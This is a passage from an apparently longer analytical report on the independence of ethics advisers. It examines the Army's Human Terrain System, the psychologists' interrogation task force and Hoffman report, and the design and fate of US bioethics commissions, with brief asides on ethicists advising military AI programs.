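The report also cites Alexander Leighton, who worked for two US government agencies during the Second World War and concluded that administrators used social science "the way a drunk uses a lamppost", for support rather than light. A commander who already had a plan could likewise use an anthropologist's report to justify it.

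### Why the 2009 report rejected HTS

The association then had the commission study HTS. The commission's chair, Robert Albro, said in ASIS International's *Anthropology and the Army* (2010) that the research included dozens of interviews with current and former participants about their training, their relations with the units and how they stored data. Circling the Lion's Den (2009) reports from the commission's findings that HTS by then had 417 employees, 49 of whom held doctorates.

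According to Albro's commission, military missions determined the research that HTS staff did, nobody outside reviewed it, and it served the goals of counterinsurgency. The research also took place in a war and in a potentially coercive setting. The commission concluded that ethnographic research under these conditions "can no longer be considered a legitimate professional exercise of anthropology."

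A hypothetical interview shows why the differences between ordinary fieldwork and work on a Human Terrain Team mattered more in combination than any one did alone. Suppose an anthropologist wants to know who settles land disputes in a village. In ordinary fieldwork, she chooses the question herself, and a research ethics board has usually reviewed her plan. The villager can send her away, and if he talks, she can leave his name out of what she publishes. On a Human Terrain Team, the brigade may need the answer for its next operation, and no outside board has reviewed the risks. The villager sees an armed patrol behind her and may think it unwise to refuse.

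His answer then goes to the brigade's staff, with a name and a place attached. An officer may use it to decide whom to consult about a new well or whose house to search. The anthropologist may never find out how it was used. Even if she is honest and kind throughout, she can't promise the villager anything about the consequences of talking to her.

The commission's argument was about promises that nobody in the job could keep, so it didn't depend on showing that a team member had behaved badly. It is also difficult to rebut with success stories, because many harmless interviews would not give the next villager a real choice.

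The program's purpose was also unclear. According to a *Chronicle of Higher Education* article quoted in *Human Terrain Systems Report from the Am. Anth Association* (cmenzies, 2009), the commission suggested that three Pentagon officials would give three different answers about whether HTS did research, gathered intelligence or taught commanders about culture. The distinction matters because research has rules to protect participants, while intelligence is generally meant for use against someone.

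Even in 2009 the commission left room for other kinds of cooperation with the military. According to the website of the documentary Human Terrain, the commission recommended that the association stress to job seekers that HTS was incompatible with the discipline's ethics. It did not propose punishing anyone who took a job with HTS.

### The defenders' case

The program's founders argued that troops who misunderstand a society will do more harm there. If an anthropologist can explain that a crowd has gathered for a funeral and not for an attack, her refusal to help the Army also harms people. Peacock and colleagues partly agreed, writing that staying away could sometimes prevent anthropologists from upholding their ethical commitments.

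The best evidence in defense of HTS comes from the officers who used its teams. Price cites four interview studies in which commanders credited HTS with reducing the use of force and improving their dealings with local leaders. Officers also valued having someone around who didn't think like a soldier.

Former team members have complained that outsiders dominated the debate. Pierce and Kerr (2012), who describe HTS work in northeast Baghdad, note that most of the arguments came from people with no direct experience of the program. In Small Wars Journal, researchers from the National Defense University criticized a *USA Today* reporter who had planned to quote from an outdated draft of their book on HTS.

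The interviews with commanders are evidence that commanders found the teams useful. They can't show whether fewer Afghans or Iraqis died, because nobody compared similar brigades with and without teams, and the people being studied didn't give the ratings. Price concedes that the teams' contributions are difficult to quantify, and the foreword to Sims's book refers to "the absence of a strong empirical record of the program". Even a clear fall in violence wouldn't resolve the problem of consent, although it would make the harm of refusing to help much harder to dismiss.

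Connable (2009), a Marine major, also criticized the program, arguing in *All our eggs in a broken basket* that HTS was undermining the military's own efforts to train its people in foreign cultures. The sociologist Paul Joseph, whom Price cites, thought the concept failed because it did not change the strategy of the war. Advisers could help a brigade behave more sensibly where it was deployed without affecting the decision to deploy it.

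Price wants the Army to keep this kind of expertise, but he expects that if brigades had permanent teams, the team leader would become one more staff officer and the unconventional thinking would disappear. He also objects to intelligence jobs that require a top-secret clearance before applying, because they shut out academics and attract people who already share the defense world's outlook. Although he defends embedding, he has much the same worry as its critics, that an adviser who belongs completely to the unit has less to tell it.

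### Deaths, money and management

The association's five objections had not concerned the safety of HTS team members, but three of the program's social scientists died. A roadside bomb killed Michael Bhatia in Khost in May 2008, and a bomb at a council building in Baghdad killed Nicole Suveges that June. In November 2008 an Afghan man whom Paula Loyd was interviewing in Kandahar province threw fuel over her and set her on fire, and she died of her burns in January 2009. Her teammate Don Ayala shot the attacker dead after the team had restrained him, and later pleaded guilty to voluntary manslaughter.

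The program cost almost $800 million over seven years according to Green, and $726 million according to CounterPunch's *Remaking the Human Terrain* (2015). Green estimates that bad management wasted hundreds of millions of dollars. In the rush to fill posts, HTS often hired people without interviewing them. Some were excellent and others wholly unqualified, and HTS paid both groups high salaries.

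When the staff changed from contractors to government employees in 2009, more than a third of those deployed quit. One soldier with no background in civilian finance then had to handle everyone's timesheets. Employees regularly claimed to work more than twelve hours a day, seven days a week. When one team leader limited the hours people could claim, a manager with no authority to fire anyone forced him out of the war zone. Price adds that Army investigators found some evidence of sexual harassment.

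The Army replaced the program's leadership in June 2010, and Green describes a recovery afterward. Managers hired more carefully, dropouts during training fell by 61%, and Army auditors gave the program a good report in 2014. Green worked in human resources there and has a reason to present the program as having recovered, but he criticizes the early years enough to be fairly credible about the later ones. The reforms he describes dealt with payroll, travel and recruitment, and he doesn't claim that they gave villagers a safer way to refuse an interview.

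HTS closed on September 30, 2014, without an announcement. The Army confirmed the date only after an inquiry for CounterPunch's *The Rise and Fall of the Human Terrain System* (2015).

### Did the anthropologists change anything?

The association had few ways to enforce its conclusion. Anthropologists need neither a license nor membership in the association to work, and since 1998 its code had stated that the association would not judge complaints of unethical conduct. The commission was formed in 2005 partly because of the question of whether the association's newspaper should print job advertisements from intelligence agencies. Peacock and colleagues proposed that a three-person committee vet doubtful advertisements. The committee's strictest option would be to replace an advertisement with the employer's contact details and a note advising readers to consult the code.

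HTS grew after the board condemned it in 2007, when the program had barely begun, which is strong evidence that disapproval alone didn't stop it. It later fielded 31 teams by Price's count, and its yearly budget passed $150 million. Congress withheld tens of millions of dollars in 2009 and 2010, but judging by Green's account, it did so because of the management problems. The program left Iraq with the troops in 2012 and shrank in Afghanistan as brigades went home and federal budgets fell, though Price thinks the anthropologists' criticism and the press coverage hurried its end.

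The boycott probably had more effect on recruitment. Price believes academic hostility lowers the quality of the people a program like HTS can attract. But the commission had found very few anthropologists collecting data in the field for the military even in October 2007, and HTS was willing to hire almost anyone, including political scientists and people trained in the humanities. So the boycott's effect is hard to separate from that of the Army's own carelessness. If the boycott did keep good anthropologists away, some Afghans may have had worse-trained interviewers, a harm the association's supporters seldom discuss.

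Public criticism may also have made the program more secretive. Green writes that HTS was wide open to journalists in 2009 but much more closed after 2010, because its managers felt that openness had hurt it. Outsiders then had less information, and most of it came from disgruntled employees.

The association did establish what work anthropologists could decently call anthropology. By the end of 2009, the cmenzies post treated the argument as more or less settled within the profession. In 2012 the association put "do no harm" first in a rewritten set of principles. A young anthropologist offered a job with the military would now know what most of her colleagues thought of it and why. That knowledge is useful, but it only protects people who care what the profession thinks.

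### The psychologists' task force

The American Psychological Association had power that the anthropologists lacked, because states license psychologists and many state boards base their rules on the association's ethics code. Military psychologists need a license too, so if the association clearly stated that some kind of work was unethical, those who did it could be risking their careers.

In November 2004 the *New York Times* reported Red Cross allegations that psychologists at Guantanamo had taken part in coercion "tantamount to torture". The American Psychological Association (APA) set up a task force on ethics and national security the following year, and a decade later it hired a law firm to investigate. *Independent Review Relating to APA Ethics Guidelines, National Security Interrogations, and Torture* (Hoffman, Carter and colleagues, 2015) drew on more than 50,000 documents and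 interviews with 148 people. It concluded that APA officials had colluded with Defense Department officials to produce loose guidelines that added nothing significant to the military's own rules.

By their account, the outcome depended largely on who was on the task force. The association's staff had first proposed a fairly balanced list of ten names. Then Debra Dunivin, the Army's lead psychologist supporting interrogations at Guantanamo, sent a letter saying who should be on it. The selection committee also had a binder of 111 nominees, about 70% of whom had no military or government job. It chose six people from the Defense Department, five of whom Dunivin had named. Three outsiders also had votes, but the chair did not.

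Dunivin was married to Russ Newman, one of the association's most powerful executives. Newman helped plan the task force and took part in its meetings, and nobody disclosed the conflict of interest. The association's ethics director, Stephen Behnke, wrote nearly all the messages the chair sent to the members under her name. Behind the scenes, Behnke worked closely with Morgan Banks, a senior Army psychologist who had helped draft the military's policy on the same subject.

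The task force met for two and a half days in June 2005. Michael Wessells, an outside member, argued that psychologists should bind themselves to the Geneva Conventions whatever the US government's position was. The Defense Department members replied that they couldn't adopt a standard at odds with American law, and one said he could not "take a public stand opposed to the U.S. government". He may well have been right about the limits of his job, but those limits also kept him from giving independent advice about it.

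An early draft would have barred psychologists from advising on techniques that cause psychological distress, with a large exception for preventing violence. The final version replaced this with a passage Banks had handwritten, which contained no such ban. The report prohibited torture and cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment, at a time when the government defined torture very narrowly. It also adopted Banks's formula that interrogations should be "safe, legal, ethical and effective", which did not explain how to judge whether a technique such as keeping a prisoner awake for three nights was ethical.

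Hoffman and colleagues don't think the six votes alone settled the matter. Bryce Lefever, a Navy psychologist, also wanted specific limits, though much looser ones than Wessells did, and gave up when the association's leaders showed no interest. The association's board used its emergency powers to adopt the report as policy less than a week after the meeting.

Hoffman and colleagues found that the association's main motive was to "curry favor" with the Defense Department, which was one of the largest employers of psychologists and gave the field millions of dollars in grants and contracts. The department was also deciding at the time how large a role psychologists would have in interrogations, and the association feared that psychiatrists might get the lead. The motive was partly the material interest that Stigler described, except that the profession gained rather than individual officials.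 The friendships and the marriage fit Kwak's cultural capture better.

The anthropologists' commission also had members who worked in security, including one at a national weapons laboratory and one at Marine Corps intelligence, but it still warned anthropologists against the Human Terrain System (HTS). It differed from the psychologists' body mainly in how balanced its membership was, how long it worked and how openly.

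| | Anthropologists' commission, 2006–2007 | Psychologists' task force, 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Members | Eight, from skeptics to people working in military institutions | Ten, with six of the nine votes held by Defense Department people |
| Time | More than a year | Two months of emails and two and a half days of meetings |
| Openness | Monthly articles in the association's newspaper | A private email list and private consultation with Army psychologists |
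| Drafting | The members, working in three subcommittees | The association's ethics director |
| Conclusion on the disputed work | HTS unlikely to meet the code | Psychologists may support interrogations |

Despite the psychologists' case, such a body can include some people from the military. Peacock and colleagues needed people who knew how secrecy worked, but those people were a minority, and a skeptical colleague had time to answer them before the report came out.

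### The fight over the Hoffman report

The American Psychological Association accepted the review's findings in July 2015. Susan McDaniel, of the committee that oversaw the review, spoke of "previously unknown and troubling instances of collusion" (Social Science Space, 2015). Aalbers and Teo stress in *The American Psychological Association and the torture complex* that the association's staff had acted against the will of its members. In a 2008 referendum, about 59% of voters had opposed letting psychologists work at detention sites that violated international law, except on behalf of the detainees.

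The Society for Military Psychology, the association's military division, rejects the report and collects its objections on its *Hoffman Report* page. Its members have argued that the armed forces had already banned abusive methods by 2005, so rules that matched the military's were not permissive. Hoffman and colleagues maintain that the guidance of the time still did not prohibit stress positions or sleep deprivation. This disagreement is central because coordinating with the Army would look very different if the Army's rules had been strict.

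Banks, Dunivin and a third retired military psychologist, Larry James, sued the association and the law firm for defamation. The courts have spent years on whether the suit can proceed. In *Banks v. Hoffman* (2025), the full District of Columbia Court of Appeals upheld a local law that lets defendants seek early dismissal of suits meant to silence criticism, but did not rule on the report's accuracy. The case was still pending in June 2026, when the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press (2026) filed a brief about "actual malice", the rule that public figures must show a publisher knew a statement was false or recklessly ignored the truth.

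The report's acknowledged weaknesses are that the investigators could not compel testimony, had no security clearance, and were asking about events ten years old. They cleared the association of some charges, finding no evidence that its officials actually knew about the program of "enhanced" interrogation. Critics had long suspected that a 2002 change to the ethics code, which let psychologists obey an order that conflicted with the code, was made to help interrogators. Hoffman and colleagues found that the important changes came before the attacks of September 11, 2001. Investigators who wanted only to condemn the association would probably have left these findings out. The report also relies on the emails and the membership list, which don't depend on anyone's memory.

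### The ban and its enforcement

In August 2015 the American Psychological Association's governing council voted 157 to 1 to bar psychologists from taking part in national security interrogations. At Guantanamo and similar sites, they could work only for the detainees or for an independent human rights body, or treat military personnel. In 2018 the council voted down a request from military psychologists to treat detainees as well.

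The *New York Times* reported at the end of 2015, within months of the ban, that the general responsible for Guantanamo had withdrawn psychologists from much of their work with detainees because of the new rules. The Army never made a comparable concession to the anthropologists. Licensing is the most likely reason for the difference, though the timing also helped. The worst interrogations were long over, so the military could give up psychologists more easily in 2015 than in 2005.

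Hoffman and colleagues concluded that the association had mishandled complaints against prominent national security psychologists in order to protect them. In one case, Behnke took over an investigation while the assigned investigator, who strongly believed there had been a violation, was temporarily away. The ethics committee then unanimously found no violation. The association could not have expelled Banks, who was not a member when he helped to write its rules.

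Jean Maria Arrigo, another outside member of the task force, had asked a more basic question in 2005, which was whether a professional association could enforce ethical rules on classified work at all. Complaints need a witness who can talk and documents that the committee can read. The association's president-elect rebuffed her question, but it was a good one. A flat ban is part of the answer, because an outsider can more easily find out whether a psychologist was in the interrogation room than what the psychologist advised there.

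### Who was hired to judge?

HTS is better evidence about the pressures of working inside a military unit than about what happens to ethical advice there. It hired social scientists to explain Afghan and Iraqi society to commanders, and no one asked them whether the program was ethical. An anthropologist could do that work well without ever objecting, but an ethicist in a defense AI program who never objects may not be doing an ethicist's job.

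The psychologists' task force is a closer match, since its whole purpose was to draw an ethical line for work that the Defense Department wanted to continue. The closest match in the record is an ethics opinion written for the CIA and James Mitchell, a psychologist on contract to the agency. In 2003 some people inside the CIA protested that it was unethical for Mitchell to keep taking part in interrogations. Mel Gravitz, a psychologist who had worked for the CIA as a contractor for many years, wrote the opinion. He advised reading the profession's ethics code "flexibly" and giving weight to a duty to protect the nation. Hoffman and colleagues were told that Mitchell was able to continue because of the opinion.

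## What kept government bioethics commissions independent?

The CIA got its ethics opinion on James Mitchell from a psychologist who had worked for the agency for years. For ethical questions in medicine and biological research, the US government has more often turned to public commissions. A statute or an official order sets out who appoints the members, how long they serve and what they study. Between 1974 and 2017 the country had seven such bodies with a general remit. Three were based on a statute, one on a department's own regulation, and three on an executive order, which the next president can revoke.

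Two reviews cover the first four bodies in detail: *Biomedical Ethics in U.S. Public Policy* (1993), by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, and *Society's Choices* (1995), by the Institute of Medicine. *Recommending a New Presidential Bioethics Commission*, by Wolf, Charo and colleagues, describes the later ones.

| Body | Legal basis | Who chose the members | Tenure | Agenda | Reports and effect |
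|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Commission, 1974–78 | Statute | Health secretary | Life of the commission | Congress's list, plus its own topics | Ten reports, several of which became federal rules |
| Ethics Advisory Board, 1978–80 | Department regulation | Health secretary | Until the next secretary closed it | Research proposals and the department's questions | Four documents, the main one never answered |
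| President's Commission, 1980–83 | Statute | President | Staggered four-year terms | Congress's list, the president's requests, its own topics | Ten reports, which shaped state law on death and end-of-life care |
| Biomedical Ethics Advisory Committee, 1988–89 | Statute | Twelve members of Congress | Until a seat and the chair fell vacant | Congress's list | None |
| National Bioethics Advisory Commission, 1996–2001 | Executive order | President | Ended under the next president | Topics in the order, plus others | Six reports, including policy on stored human tissue |
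| President's Council on Bioethics, 2001–09 | Executive order | President, from the chairman's nominations | At the president's pleasure | Topics in the order, plus others | About ten reports, most with few recommendations |
| Presidential Commission for the Study of Bioethical Issues, 2009–17 | Executive order | President | Ended as the presidency changed hands | Topics in the order, plus others | Ten projects, including synthetic biology and Ebola |

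### The duty to respond

In 1972 newspapers revealed that the US Public Health Service had spent forty years watching syphilis run its course in Black men around Tuskegee, Alabama, and had kept penicillin from them long after doctors knew it was the best treatment. After hearings, Congress passed the *National Research Act* (1974), which created the National Commission. The secretary of the Department of Health, Education and Welfare picked its eleven members. Exactly five had to have done research on human subjects, so researchers were always a minority. The members served for the life of the commission and elected their own chairman, and federal agencies had to hand over any information the chairman asked for.

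The department therefore chose the people who would judge its own research, which is a weakness on the first condition of independence. The Act was much stronger on the last condition, the duty to respond. It worked in three steps:

1. Within 60 days of receiving a recommendation, the secretary had to publish it in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and invite comments.
2. Within 180 days of publication, the secretary had to decide whether the recommended action was appropriate.
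3. If it was, the secretary had to act as fast as was feasible. If it wasn't, the secretary had to publish the refusal with "an adequate statement of the reasons".

The secretary could still reject the advice, but could not lawfully file it and carry on, as the manager in the targeting example did.

The commission's first report went through this process quickly. In 1973 the department had proposed rules for research on human fetuses, and a revised version the next year caused an uproar. Congress gave the new commission four months to address the question. Until the commission reported, the Act barred the department from funding research on a living fetus before or after an abortion, unless the research was meant to save that fetus. The commission delivered its recommendations in May 1975. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, they had become federal regulations by July, though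 the Institute of Medicine describes the department's first response as proposed regulations.

The Office of Technology Assessment credits the duty to respond for this speed. The Institute of Medicine thinks the department's own need for rules mattered at least as much, and the funding ban suggests that it's right, because the ban gave the department good reason to want the matter settled. The commission's recommendations were also similar to what the department's officials had originally drafted. The officials' rules had caused an outcry, but the commission's version won praise from all sides. The episode is good evidence that an independent body can make a rule acceptable, but it can't show that a duty to respond will move a department that doesn't want to act.

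The duty to respond worked poorly for the later reports, because the department began to ignore it after the commission closed in 1978. The department largely disregarded the report on psychosurgery. It proposed regulations on research with people in mental institutions but never finished them, which the Office of Technology Assessment calls a violation of the law. The Act set no penalty for failing to respond, and the commissioners who might have complained had disbanded. Congress had also repealed that part of the Act in the 1978 statute that set up the next commission.

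That statute, Congress's *Public Law 95-622* (1978), gave the President's Commission a wider version of the same power by requiring every federal agency to respond to its recommendations. The commission had to publish a yearly list of its recommendations and what the agencies had done about them. The statute also told the commission to arrange security clearances for members who needed to see classified material, and any adviser on military AI would want the same access. In March 1982, the Federal Register (1982) published recommendations affecting 19 agencies for public comment. The commission also recommended what became the Common Rule, a single set of protections for people in federally supported research. Agencies adopted it only in 1991, which shows that the deadline for replying to recommendations did not make agencies adopt them promptly.

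As a matter of policy, the President's Commission made few specific recommendations, so most of its reports gave the agencies little to answer. It had more influence on readers outside the government. *Defining Death* (1981) offered a model law that the American Bar Association and the American Medical Association both endorsed, and states across the country changed their laws to match. Probably its most influential report, on when to forgo life-sustaining treatment, was one Congress hadn't asked for. The Government Printing Office sold it at cost, and it became one of the office's best sellers. The National Commission had distributed its reports poorly, and the Ethics Advisory Board's were even harder to find. The freedom to choose a subject and reach readers directly seems to have helped the President's Commission more than its power to demand a reply.

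### The board with no members

The National Commission had recommended a permanent board to advise the department on individual research proposals that raised hard ethical questions. The department would have had to publish its reasons for refusing, and it found that politically harder than agreeing. It wrote the Ethics Advisory Board into its regulations, which barred the department from funding research on human in vitro fertilization (IVF) until the board had reviewed the proposal. Secretary Joseph Califano appointed 14 members. In May 1979 they completed a report on the conditions under which such research would be acceptable.

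Nobody had a legal duty to respond to this board. Its report reached Califano's successor, Patricia Harris, who had little interest in the subject. According to the Institute of Medicine, neither Harris nor any later secretary officially accepted or rejected it. In 1980 Harris disbanded the board, saying the new President's Commission made it redundant, and the department moved the board's money to the commission. But the commission had a different job. It debated broad national questions and didn't approve grants.

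Harris left the regulation in place. A scientist who wanted federal money for IVF research still needed a review by the board, and the board no longer had any members. A proposal could pass scientific review with high marks and then go no further, so scientists soon stopped applying. By the Office of Technology Assessment's count, they held back more than 100 grant applications between 1980 and 1987. The department promised a new board in 1988 and published a draft charter, which most commenters supported. Nobody signed the charter before Ronald Reagan left office, and George H. W. Bush's administration didn't revive it.

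The Institute of Medicine concludes that, with no board in place, both administrations could go from 1981 to 1992 without approving any study that used human embryos or tissues. Opponents of such research may have welcomed the result, but no official had to defend it in public, as they would have had to defend a ban. The case also shows that the usual protection for advisers, a rule against dismissing them, does not help if the government can leave their seats empty.

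Without a board, officials convened a panel in 1988 to consider whether the government should fund research that transplanted tissue from aborted fetuses into patients with Parkinson's disease. The chairman, Arlin Adams, was a retired Republican judge who opposed abortion, but 17 of the 21 members voted in favor, provided that a woman's decision to have an abortion was kept strictly separate from the research. The director of the National Institutes of Health and the director's advisory committee agreed. In November 1989 the health secretary nevertheless extended the funding ban indefinitely. The panel had been free to reach a conclusion the administration disliked, but the ban remained until Bill Clinton lifted it in January 1993.

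Congress then created a much stronger duty in the National Institutes of Health Revitalization Act of 1993. A secretary who wants to refuse funding on ethical grounds to a project that has passed scientific review must first convene an ethics board. If a majority of the board favors funding, the secretary must fund the project unless the board's advice is "arbitrary and capricious". This comes close to giving ethicists the final decision, but only when the secretary wants to block research. A troubling project that the secretary supports can go ahead without the board's review.

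### How Congress deadlocked its own committee

In 1985 Congress created a successor to the President's Commission and kept control of it. Twelve members of Congress, split evenly by party and by chamber, formed a Biomedical Ethics Board, which was to appoint and oversee an advisory committee of 14 experts and citizens.

It took nearly a year to fill the board, and the board took about two and a half more years to fill the committee. The board's twelve legislators were divided over abortion. Hostetler, in *Split on Abortion Delays Bioethics Panel*, reported that they had agreed on the twelve experts but not on the two ordinary citizens. The committee first met in September 1988, less than a week before its authority was due to expire. Congress extended its life, but one of its 14 members had died, and the committee could not meet again or spend money until the board had replaced that member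 and chosen a new chair. It did meet a second time, in February 1989. The board's senators then deadlocked over the chair, again because of abortion, and the committee never met again or issued a report.

The legislators had balanced the committee between supporters and opponents of abortion rights, but by the second meeting, which was about genetic engineering, it was becoming clear that the experts would divide differently on different subjects. The Office of Technology Assessment concludes that ideology is a "destructive criterion" for choosing such a body, partly because nobody can predict what people will think about a question that is new to them. The committee answered to twelve legislators who couldn't agree, and it didn't lose its independence to anyone in particular.

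### The removals of 2004

After that failure, presidents created the next three commissions by executive order, starting with Clinton's National Bioethics Advisory Commission. A bill summarized in *Human Research Subject Protections Act of 2000* would have given it a basis in statute, but the commission closed in 2001 without one. George W. Bush, who had just restricted federal funding for research on embryonic stem cells, replaced it with the President's Council on Bioethics.

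According to *The US President's Council on Bioethics (2001-2009)*, the chairman, Leon Kass, nominated the other seventeen members and Bush approved them all. Kass had written against human cloning, and critics thought most of the members were conservatives. The council's defenders replied that at least half the members had publicly supported making stem cell lines from embryos.

On February 27, 2004, the White House told two council members, the leading cell biologist Elizabeth Blackburn and the medical ethicist William May, that it no longer needed them. Anderson reported in *Bush dismisses council members* that both had often opposed the views of Bush and Kass.

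Blackburn believed she was removed for opposing the stem cell policy. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2004) made the case against the White House in *President's Council on Bioethics*, noting that she had recently objected to a council report on stem cells. She wrote in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that the council had left out her dissent, although she had been promised that its reports would represent every member's views. The members who joined after the removals supported the administration's positions. Some 170 researchers signed a letter of protest. The Union of Concerned Scientists argued that the change in membership broke at least the spirit of a 1972 law that requires federal advisory committees to be balanced.

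Kass wrote in the *Washington Post* that charges linking Blackburn's replacement to her opinions "are simply false", and that anyone could confirm this by looking at the views of the remaining members, according to the passage reprinted in Reason's *Bioethics Blast from the Past*. He had a point, because the White House had not removed every critic. The geneticist Janet Rowley called the dismissal an example of the administration's "absolutely destructive practices" and kept her seat at the time.

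In a later interview, Blackburn recalled that a White House official had asked during her vetting whom she had voted for. She also described herself as one of two members whom the White House had not reappointed for a second two-year term. This was more like not renewing a contract than firing someone, and the ethicist in the targeting example faced the same danger. It is suspicious that both members who left were frequent dissenters, but that doesn't prove a motive. The president didn't have to give a reason, so there was no official explanation to test. Kass's denial would have been easier to check if terms had been longer or if the president had been required to explain why he didn't reappoint members.

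### The dissolution of 2009

On March 9, 2009, less than two months after taking office, Barack Obama lifted Bush's restrictions on stem cell funding. On March 25, ten of the council's eighteen members criticized the new policy on the website of the Hastings Center, a bioethics institute. Scientific American's *Bush bioethics advisors take potshot at Obama stem cell platform* (2009) reported that they objected to Obama's claim to have lifted a "ban". Bush had allowed funding for existing stem cell lines. The Catholic News Agency (2009) quotes the ten as calling Obama's policy "a step backward". They warned that it could lead the government to fund human cloning while requiring scientists to destroy the clones. Edmund Pellegrino, who had succeeded Kass as chairman, supported the substance of their objections in a separate statement, according to Hearing Review's *Obama Stem Cell Policy Debated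 in Bioethics Forum*.

Eleven weeks later the White House dissolved the council. Letters dated June 10 told the members that their service would end the next day. Their last scheduled meeting was two weeks away, and the council's charter was due to expire on September 30.

A White House spokesman, Reid Cherlin, said the council had been "a philosophically leaning advisory group" that favored discussion over consensus. Obama wanted a commission that would offer "practical policy options". Alta Charo, who had worked on Obama's transition team, agreed that much of the council's work had resembled a "public debating society", as BioEdge's *Obama disbands bioethics council* reports. The complaint was accurate but a little unfair, because the council was following Bush's executive order, which had told it not to be guided by a need for consensus.

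BioEdge thought the members' candor had "no doubt" hastened the council's end. Pellegrino and Davis (2009), in *President's Council on Bioethics*, wrote more cautiously that the reasons for the abrupt move were unknown, and that the members had served at the president's pleasure and were owed no explanation. They mentioned one theory that the move was retaliation and another that the White House wanted to head off a paper on health care reform, which the council was about to approve and release, though they thought the paper might well have helped Obama.

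Retaliation is possible, but the simpler explanation is that a new president wanted new advisers. First Things' *Lament for a Bioethics Council* regretted the decision but called it neither surprising nor unprecedented, though the journal had close ties to five current or former members. Whatever the motive, the timing meant that the members lost the meeting at which they were due to approve the health care paper and a long report on organ transplantation. Waiting until September would have left the president just as free to choose new advisers and given the old ones time to finish their work.

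A critic at the Family Research Council, a conservative lobby group, predicted that Obama's new commission would be "a rubber stamp". The Center for Genetics and Society's *President Obama's Bioethics Commission* (2010) expected the commission's members to be much less controversial than their predecessors. The commission later examined medical experiments conducted in Guatemala between 1946 and 1948 and titled its report *"Ethically Impossible"*. Such a strong condemnation suggests that the commission was not a rubber stamp, although condemning people who have died is easier than contradicting the president who appointed you.

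### France and Britain

France created its national ethics committee in 1983 and later wrote it into law. The committee is permanent, so the government doesn't have to decide every few years whether to renew it. By 1993 it had 41 members, nearly four times as many as the early American commissions. The Office of Technology Assessment suggested that a committee this large might be harder to divide along party lines, though also harder to run. A single dismissal would also change its balance much less than losing two members changed a council of eighteen.

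Britain's Nuffield Council on Bioethics is a private body funded mainly from outside government. Ministers can't dissolve it because they didn't create it, but it lacks the official standing of a government commission and can't require a department to respond. The Office of Technology Assessment attributed part of the council's success to "unusual cooperation" from the British government, which the government was presumably free to withdraw. Outside funding also leaves the council dependent on whoever pays for its work. It is still an improvement when the advice concerns the government, because the funders have less to lose from an unwelcome report.

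Most of the foreign commissions that the Office of Technology Assessment surveyed met in private and had fewer staff than the American ones. The office didn't measure their independence, so the French and British cases are more useful as examples of possible designs than as evidence that either design works.

### Is a statute safer than an executive order?

The events of 2004 and 2009 suggest that a statute helps protect a commission. All three commissions created by executive order ended when the White House changed parties, or soon after. The first two created by statute kept working after such a change. Richard Nixon signed the law that created the National Commission, which worked under Gerald Ford and Jimmy Carter. Carter appointed the first members of the President's Commission, which published most of its reports under Ronald Reagan.

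Even so, the law protected the President's Commission only in part. The statute gave the president 90 days to appoint the members, but the commission wasn't sworn in for 14 months, and its first budget had to come from money meant for other work. Fixed terms protected members from dismissal, but the terms were staggered, so Reagan could fill seats as they expired. Only three of the original eleven members served to the end. The newcomers arrived in time to change the final report on access to health care, which kept its central argument but lost many of its examples and much of its strong language. The Institute of Medicine thought the report became an academic discussion with little effect on the public issue.

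Congress's deadlocked committee is the clearest counterexample, because it had a statute behind it and achieved nothing. The details of the two laws explain much of the difference. The President's Commission needed only seven members to do business, and members whose terms had expired could stay until their successors arrived, so it could keep working with an empty seat. In the congressional committee, one empty seat and the lack of a chair stopped all work. A statute helps if it lets advisers keep working when politicians do nothing, but it is useless, or worse, if their work depends on politicians continuing to agree.

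Another comparison, between two American states, counts against creating commissions by statute. In 1985 New Jersey's legislature passed a law creating a permanent bioethics commission. Four of its 27 members were legislators, and three of them spent much of their time trying to abolish it. The commission's work led to two state laws, but it stopped in 1991 when its funding ran out. In New York, Governor Mario Cuomo appointed a task force in 1984 without legislation. It met in private and avoided the subject of abortion. Nine years later it was still working, and the state had enacted all its recommendations in some form. A former staff member thought the closed meetings had shielded the members from political pressure.

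New York's task force shows that advisers can last a long time without a statute if somebody powerful wants them. Similarly, the three federal commissions that presidents created by executive order lasted between five and eight years, while none of the statutory ones lasted much beyond four. But New York's record doesn't prove that its task force was independent. The governor appointed every member and helped set the agenda, so the task force may have succeeded partly by recommending what the governor could accept. Federal commissions created by executive order have a similar problem, because the president who has a reason to keep a commission going is also the person it most needs to be able to contradict.

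Either arrangement can fail if a commission loses its funding. The Office of Technology Assessment considered funding the most important factor in a commission's success. Congress stopped funding the office itself in 1995 but left the law that had created it on the books. To survive an unwelcome report, a commission needs several years of funding in advance as well as a legal basis.

Seven federal bodies are too few to settle the question, and each worked in different political conditions. On this evidence, a statute is useful for protections that are hard to secure without a law, such as fixed terms, access to documents and a duty to respond that the next president can't cancel alone. It doesn't ensure good appointments. The statutes didn't last either, because Congress gave all three commissions an end date. Senator Edward Kennedy tried to extend the President's Commission to 1984, but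 Congress gave it only three more months. Apart from the congressional committee's two meetings, the country then had no general bioethics commission until 1996.

An executive order has the opposite weakness, because a president who doesn't want advice can choose not to issue one. Donald Trump appointed no bioethics commission in his first term. Five years after the last commission closed, Wolf and colleagues, convened by the leadership of the National Academy of Sciences, found that the United States still had none and urged Joe Biden to create one. They listed subjects that no earlier commission had taken up, including the use of AI in medicine.

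## How did bioethicists fare inside laboratories and companies?

The presidential commissions worked at a distance from the laboratories they discussed. From about 1990, research funders and biotechnology companies also paid ethicists to work closer to the science, hoping that earlier advice would have more effect on the research. Publicly funded ethicists could publish largely what they liked but had little say over the research. Those who advised companies often had to rely on the company to tell them what it was doing.

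### The genome project's ethics budget

In October 1988 James Watson, the new head of genome research at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), took a reporter's question at a press conference and announced, on his own initiative, that 3 to 5 percent of the budget would go to studying the ethical, legal and social implications (ELSI) of the work. Congress liked the idea enough to give the Department of Energy, the NIH's partner in the Human Genome Project, a 3 percent set-aside as well. The Institute of Medicine gives the project's expected cost as about $3 billion over 15 years, so even 3 percent would come to about $90 million. Some geneticists thought the money should go to laboratory research, and a few called the program welfare for bioethicists.

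A fixed share meant that the ethics budget grew with the science budget and didn't depend on how the previous year's papers were received. But the NIH's genome center, which paid for the sequencing, also ran the ethics grants. Outside reviewers scored the applications, as they do for other NIH grants, and the center made the awards. Dolan, Lee and Cho ask whether science policy in the public interest can exist inside a set-aside from the genome institute's own budget.

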